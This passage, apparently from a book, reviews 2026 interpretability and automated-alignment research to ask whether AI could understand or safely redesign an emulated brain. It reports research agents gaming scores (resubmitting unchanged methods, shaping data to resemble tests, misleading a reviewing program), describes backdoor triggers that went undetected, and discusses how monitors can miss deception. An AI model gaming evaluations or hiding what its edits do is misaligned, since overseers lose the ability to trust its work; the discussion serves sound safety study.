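*MechRL* (2026) trains a program to remove connections from a network until only the circuit for one behaviour remains, and rewards it if interventions show that the circuit is faithful. Older automatic methods start a new search for every behaviour. After training on twelve behaviours, this program also found faithful circuits for behaviours it hadn't been trained on, without a new search for each. That could matter a great deal for a brain, where the work would be hopeless if experience with one mechanism did nothing to speed up the next. However, the program only identifies the connections, not what they compute, and somebody has to specify the behaviour first.

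Other agents also attempt the explanation. The one in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) receives a task and a circuit, designs its own experiments, and revises its hypotheses based on the results. Its conclusions appeared competitive with those of earlier human analysts. But the paper argues that agreement with published analyses is a poor test, because many circuits have no established correct explanation and the agent's answers can vary a lot between runs. An agent that corrected a human mistake would score lower, and one that had seen the published analysis in training could score well without doing any analysis. As a first step, the paper proposes a score based on whether parts function similarly, which requires no human answer. Networks with known circuits, such as those in *InterpBench*, avoid the problem but are much simpler than anything an agent would face in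 a brain.

### Improving a score without an explanation

The most impressive results come from agents that do not have to explain anything. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to fix ten ways in which language models behave badly, such as flattering users or stating things they have privately judged false. Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and used it to train a small language model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores. The agents worked for up to 48 hours.

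The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one a method closes:

closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. If a method closes 0.5 of the gap on one test and 0.08 on another, the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.08) = 0.2. If it closes none of the gap on even one test, the score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by working only on the easiest test.

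For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers chose, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers 20 percent. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

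These scores measure behaviour on tests that people chose in advance, so they can improve without anyone knowing what changed inside the model. Anthropic's post about the work is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later paper more accurately claims success only for "well-characterized" failures. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods did not generalise.

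A similar team of agents could try hundreds of training programmes on copies of the man who fears dogs and keep the one that calmed him most. This would be powerful trial and error, but like any training it would improve only what the operator measured. The agents might also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data to resemble the test, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. (Some attempts did more than one of these.) Only the repeated submissions scored near the top, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

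Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one agent at about $4 an hour, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, an hour's study of each of the 86 billion neurons would cost $344 billion with agents instead of $12.9 trillion with people. The lower figure excludes the computing needed for the experiments, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's. Still, it suggests that the number of working hours may not be the main obstacle for long, although somebody would still have to check the quality of the work.

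### Reading and writing weights

In November 2026, researchers tested whether language models can work out what a network does by reading its weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) traces the idea to a post that Takehi and colleagues at MIT published on 2 November. They reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could read, write and edit the weights of other networks without training them. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute began trying to reproduce the results the next day.

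They first asked Astra to write a network that plays a simple version of Breakout, the game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Astra had to supply all 20,486 weights in one reply, without running any code. Three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307, while the original post reported 517. A network that Takehi and colleagues trained by trial and error for 500 million steps scored 25, but this is a weak comparison because other researchers have reached about 679 with better settings. To check that Astra was not remembering an existing network, the team asked for versions of the game with the board reversed or upside down. Astra's ordinary network scored almost nothing on these, but the networks it wrote for them averaged 515.

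Next, the team gave the Breakout network and the rules of the game to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate the weights into an ordinary program. The models could analyse the weights with code but were not allowed to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions the team tested. Only 815 of the network's weights were nonzero. The network ignored the bricks. Two units tracked the ball's direction, four predicted where it would land, and the next layer moved the paddle there.

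This does measure understanding, because the models had to predict what the network would do without running it, which is close to the standard that Gao and Ganguli borrowed from Feynman. But Astra had written the network by thinking of a strategy and translating it into weights, so there was a short program to recover. Recognising handwritten digits has no such program, and Astra's networks for that task got 50 percent right, compared with 82 percent for matching each image to the average image of each digit and 97 percent for ordinary training.

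Trained networks were also much harder to read. Astra and Opus 5.5 correctly named the game for each of four trained networks in three out of three attempts, and could not do so when the team shuffled the weights. However, each first-layer weight in these networks corresponds to a known board square and kind of object, so a person can also guess the game from a simple picture of the weights' sizes. The team then trained networks on three games not in the original experiment. In one, moles pop up from nine holes and the player must hit them. Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but incorrectly described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. The player hits a mole by choosing the action that does nothing in the other games.

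Ahmed found a similar pattern when he gave Opus 5.5 the weights of small image-recognition networks, each with about 125,000 weights, as plain text. Some of its deductions were accurate, such as that one network had stopped after about three training steps. But it mistook a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57 percent accuracy for one that recognised animals, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Ahmed also reordered the outputs of a network trained on a famous set of pictures of vehicles and animals. Opus 5.5 still found which outputs belonged together, but it assumed the usual order and misnamed all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. He concludes that it combined local arithmetic with a memory of well-known datasets. Most of his tests were single runs without a calculator, and he accepts that following so many weights by hand may be beyond any reader. An AI that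 read an emulated brain in this way would probably interpret features that resembled textbook descriptions more accurately than those peculiar to one person.

Edits to weights are weaker evidence of understanding, because an edit can raise a score for reasons the editor does not understand. Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra changed 0.016 percent of a small language model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Goworek and colleagues cite a critic who found that the model had mostly stopped getting stuck in loops and had not become better at mathematics. The gain also shrank sharply under other settings. In a more controlled comparison, *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gave editing models the weights of a language model and sixteen worked examples of a task, and reported that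 their edits can match fine-tuning. This is an achievement for a method without conventional training, but fine-tuning requires no understanding of the network, so matching it does not demonstrate understanding.

### Whether a complete account is possible

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability first hoped to explain whole networks, and they now disagree about whether to keep that goal. Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" approach, which works towards complete mechanistic understanding, from a "pragmatic" one, which judges methods by their results on particular safety tasks. Google DeepMind took the pragmatic approach when it turned away from sparse autoencoders in 2025. Barez and colleagues also warn that the gap between what networks can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as networks grow. If it does, methods will have to improve faster than networks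 to close it.

This objection is weaker for an emulated brain. AI companies replace their models with larger ones every few months, but a human brain stays the same size, so researchers could spend fifty years on one. A harder problem is that even a complete account might not be useful. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone can compress what a large network has learned into something a person could understand.

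Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede much of this in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the most optimistic recent statement about theory. They predict a theory, which they call learning mechanics, that would do for the training of networks roughly what physics does for matter. They cite simple cases that mathematicians can solve exactly, and regular laws such as the way performance improves as networks and their training data grow. But they expect the theory to cover mainly averages and other summary quantities. They think it should not try to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world. They leave the individual mechanisms to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology.

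Simon and colleagues also argue that the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information, since researchers can measure everything about a network's training, yet engineers still rely mainly on trial and error. An emulated brain would be a worse starting point, because the record of its training would be missing. Success in learning mechanics would help an operator predict the effects of doubling the cortex or speeding up learning, but it would not identify which connections make a particular person afraid of dogs.

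### An explanation that no person can follow

Perhaps an AI could understand an emulated brain in more detail than any person can. It might propose to cure the man's fear by changing 40,000 connections, for reasons that would fill a million pages. A person could still test the AI as he would test a human researcher, by checking its predictions about untried changes. If the predictions kept coming true, the operator could carry out a redesign without understanding it, much as doctors have long used anaesthetics without fully understanding how they work.

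The test works only for effects that people know to look for and can wait to see. To be fairly confident that a change goes badly wrong in no more than one situation in a million, the operator needs about three million trials without a failure. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty with AI models. Agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test, and progress is slow when a failure appears only after days of activity. Some effects of a redesigned brain might take decades to appear.

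Testing is even weaker if the AI wants to deceive. With full access, the operator can compare the brain before and after the edit and list every connection that changed, so the AI could not hide where it had intervened, but it might hide what the changes do. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which had been altered by further training so that a certain keyword made it write gibberish. Astra picked out the altered model in 7 of 10 attempts, but guessing would do at least that well about one time in six, and it never found the keyword. In a harder version, Astra had to choose between two sets of changes to a model, one harmless and one with a hidden trigger. It did no better than chance, and in 64 attempts it never identified the trigger or its effect. A person with a trigger like that in his brain could behave normally in every test.

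People would therefore want other AIs to check the work, and Chen and colleagues' study shows some ways to do this. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. One monitoring program checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the final test. However, the monitor that approved the code ran on the same language model as the agents, and two copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. It would be safer to use models from different developers and reward the checker for finding mistakes.

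It would be better for the AI to turn its understanding into something people can check. As a small example, nobody has to trust the models that translated the Breakout network, because anyone who can program can read the result and compare its moves with the network's. An AI might likewise write a short program for the circuit that links dogs to alarm, which the operator could try out in the circuit's place. If no short program exists, as may be true of whatever makes someone patient, people could only rely on testing.

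Even then, people would have to decide what counts as an improvement. An AI could correctly predict that a change will make the man braver and less attached to his family, but that wouldn't settle whether he should have it. Asking the altered man wouldn't settle it either, because he might be delighted with a change that the original would have refused. The man has to choose beforehand, and he can do that only if the AI's predictions are in words he understands and cover the things he cares about.
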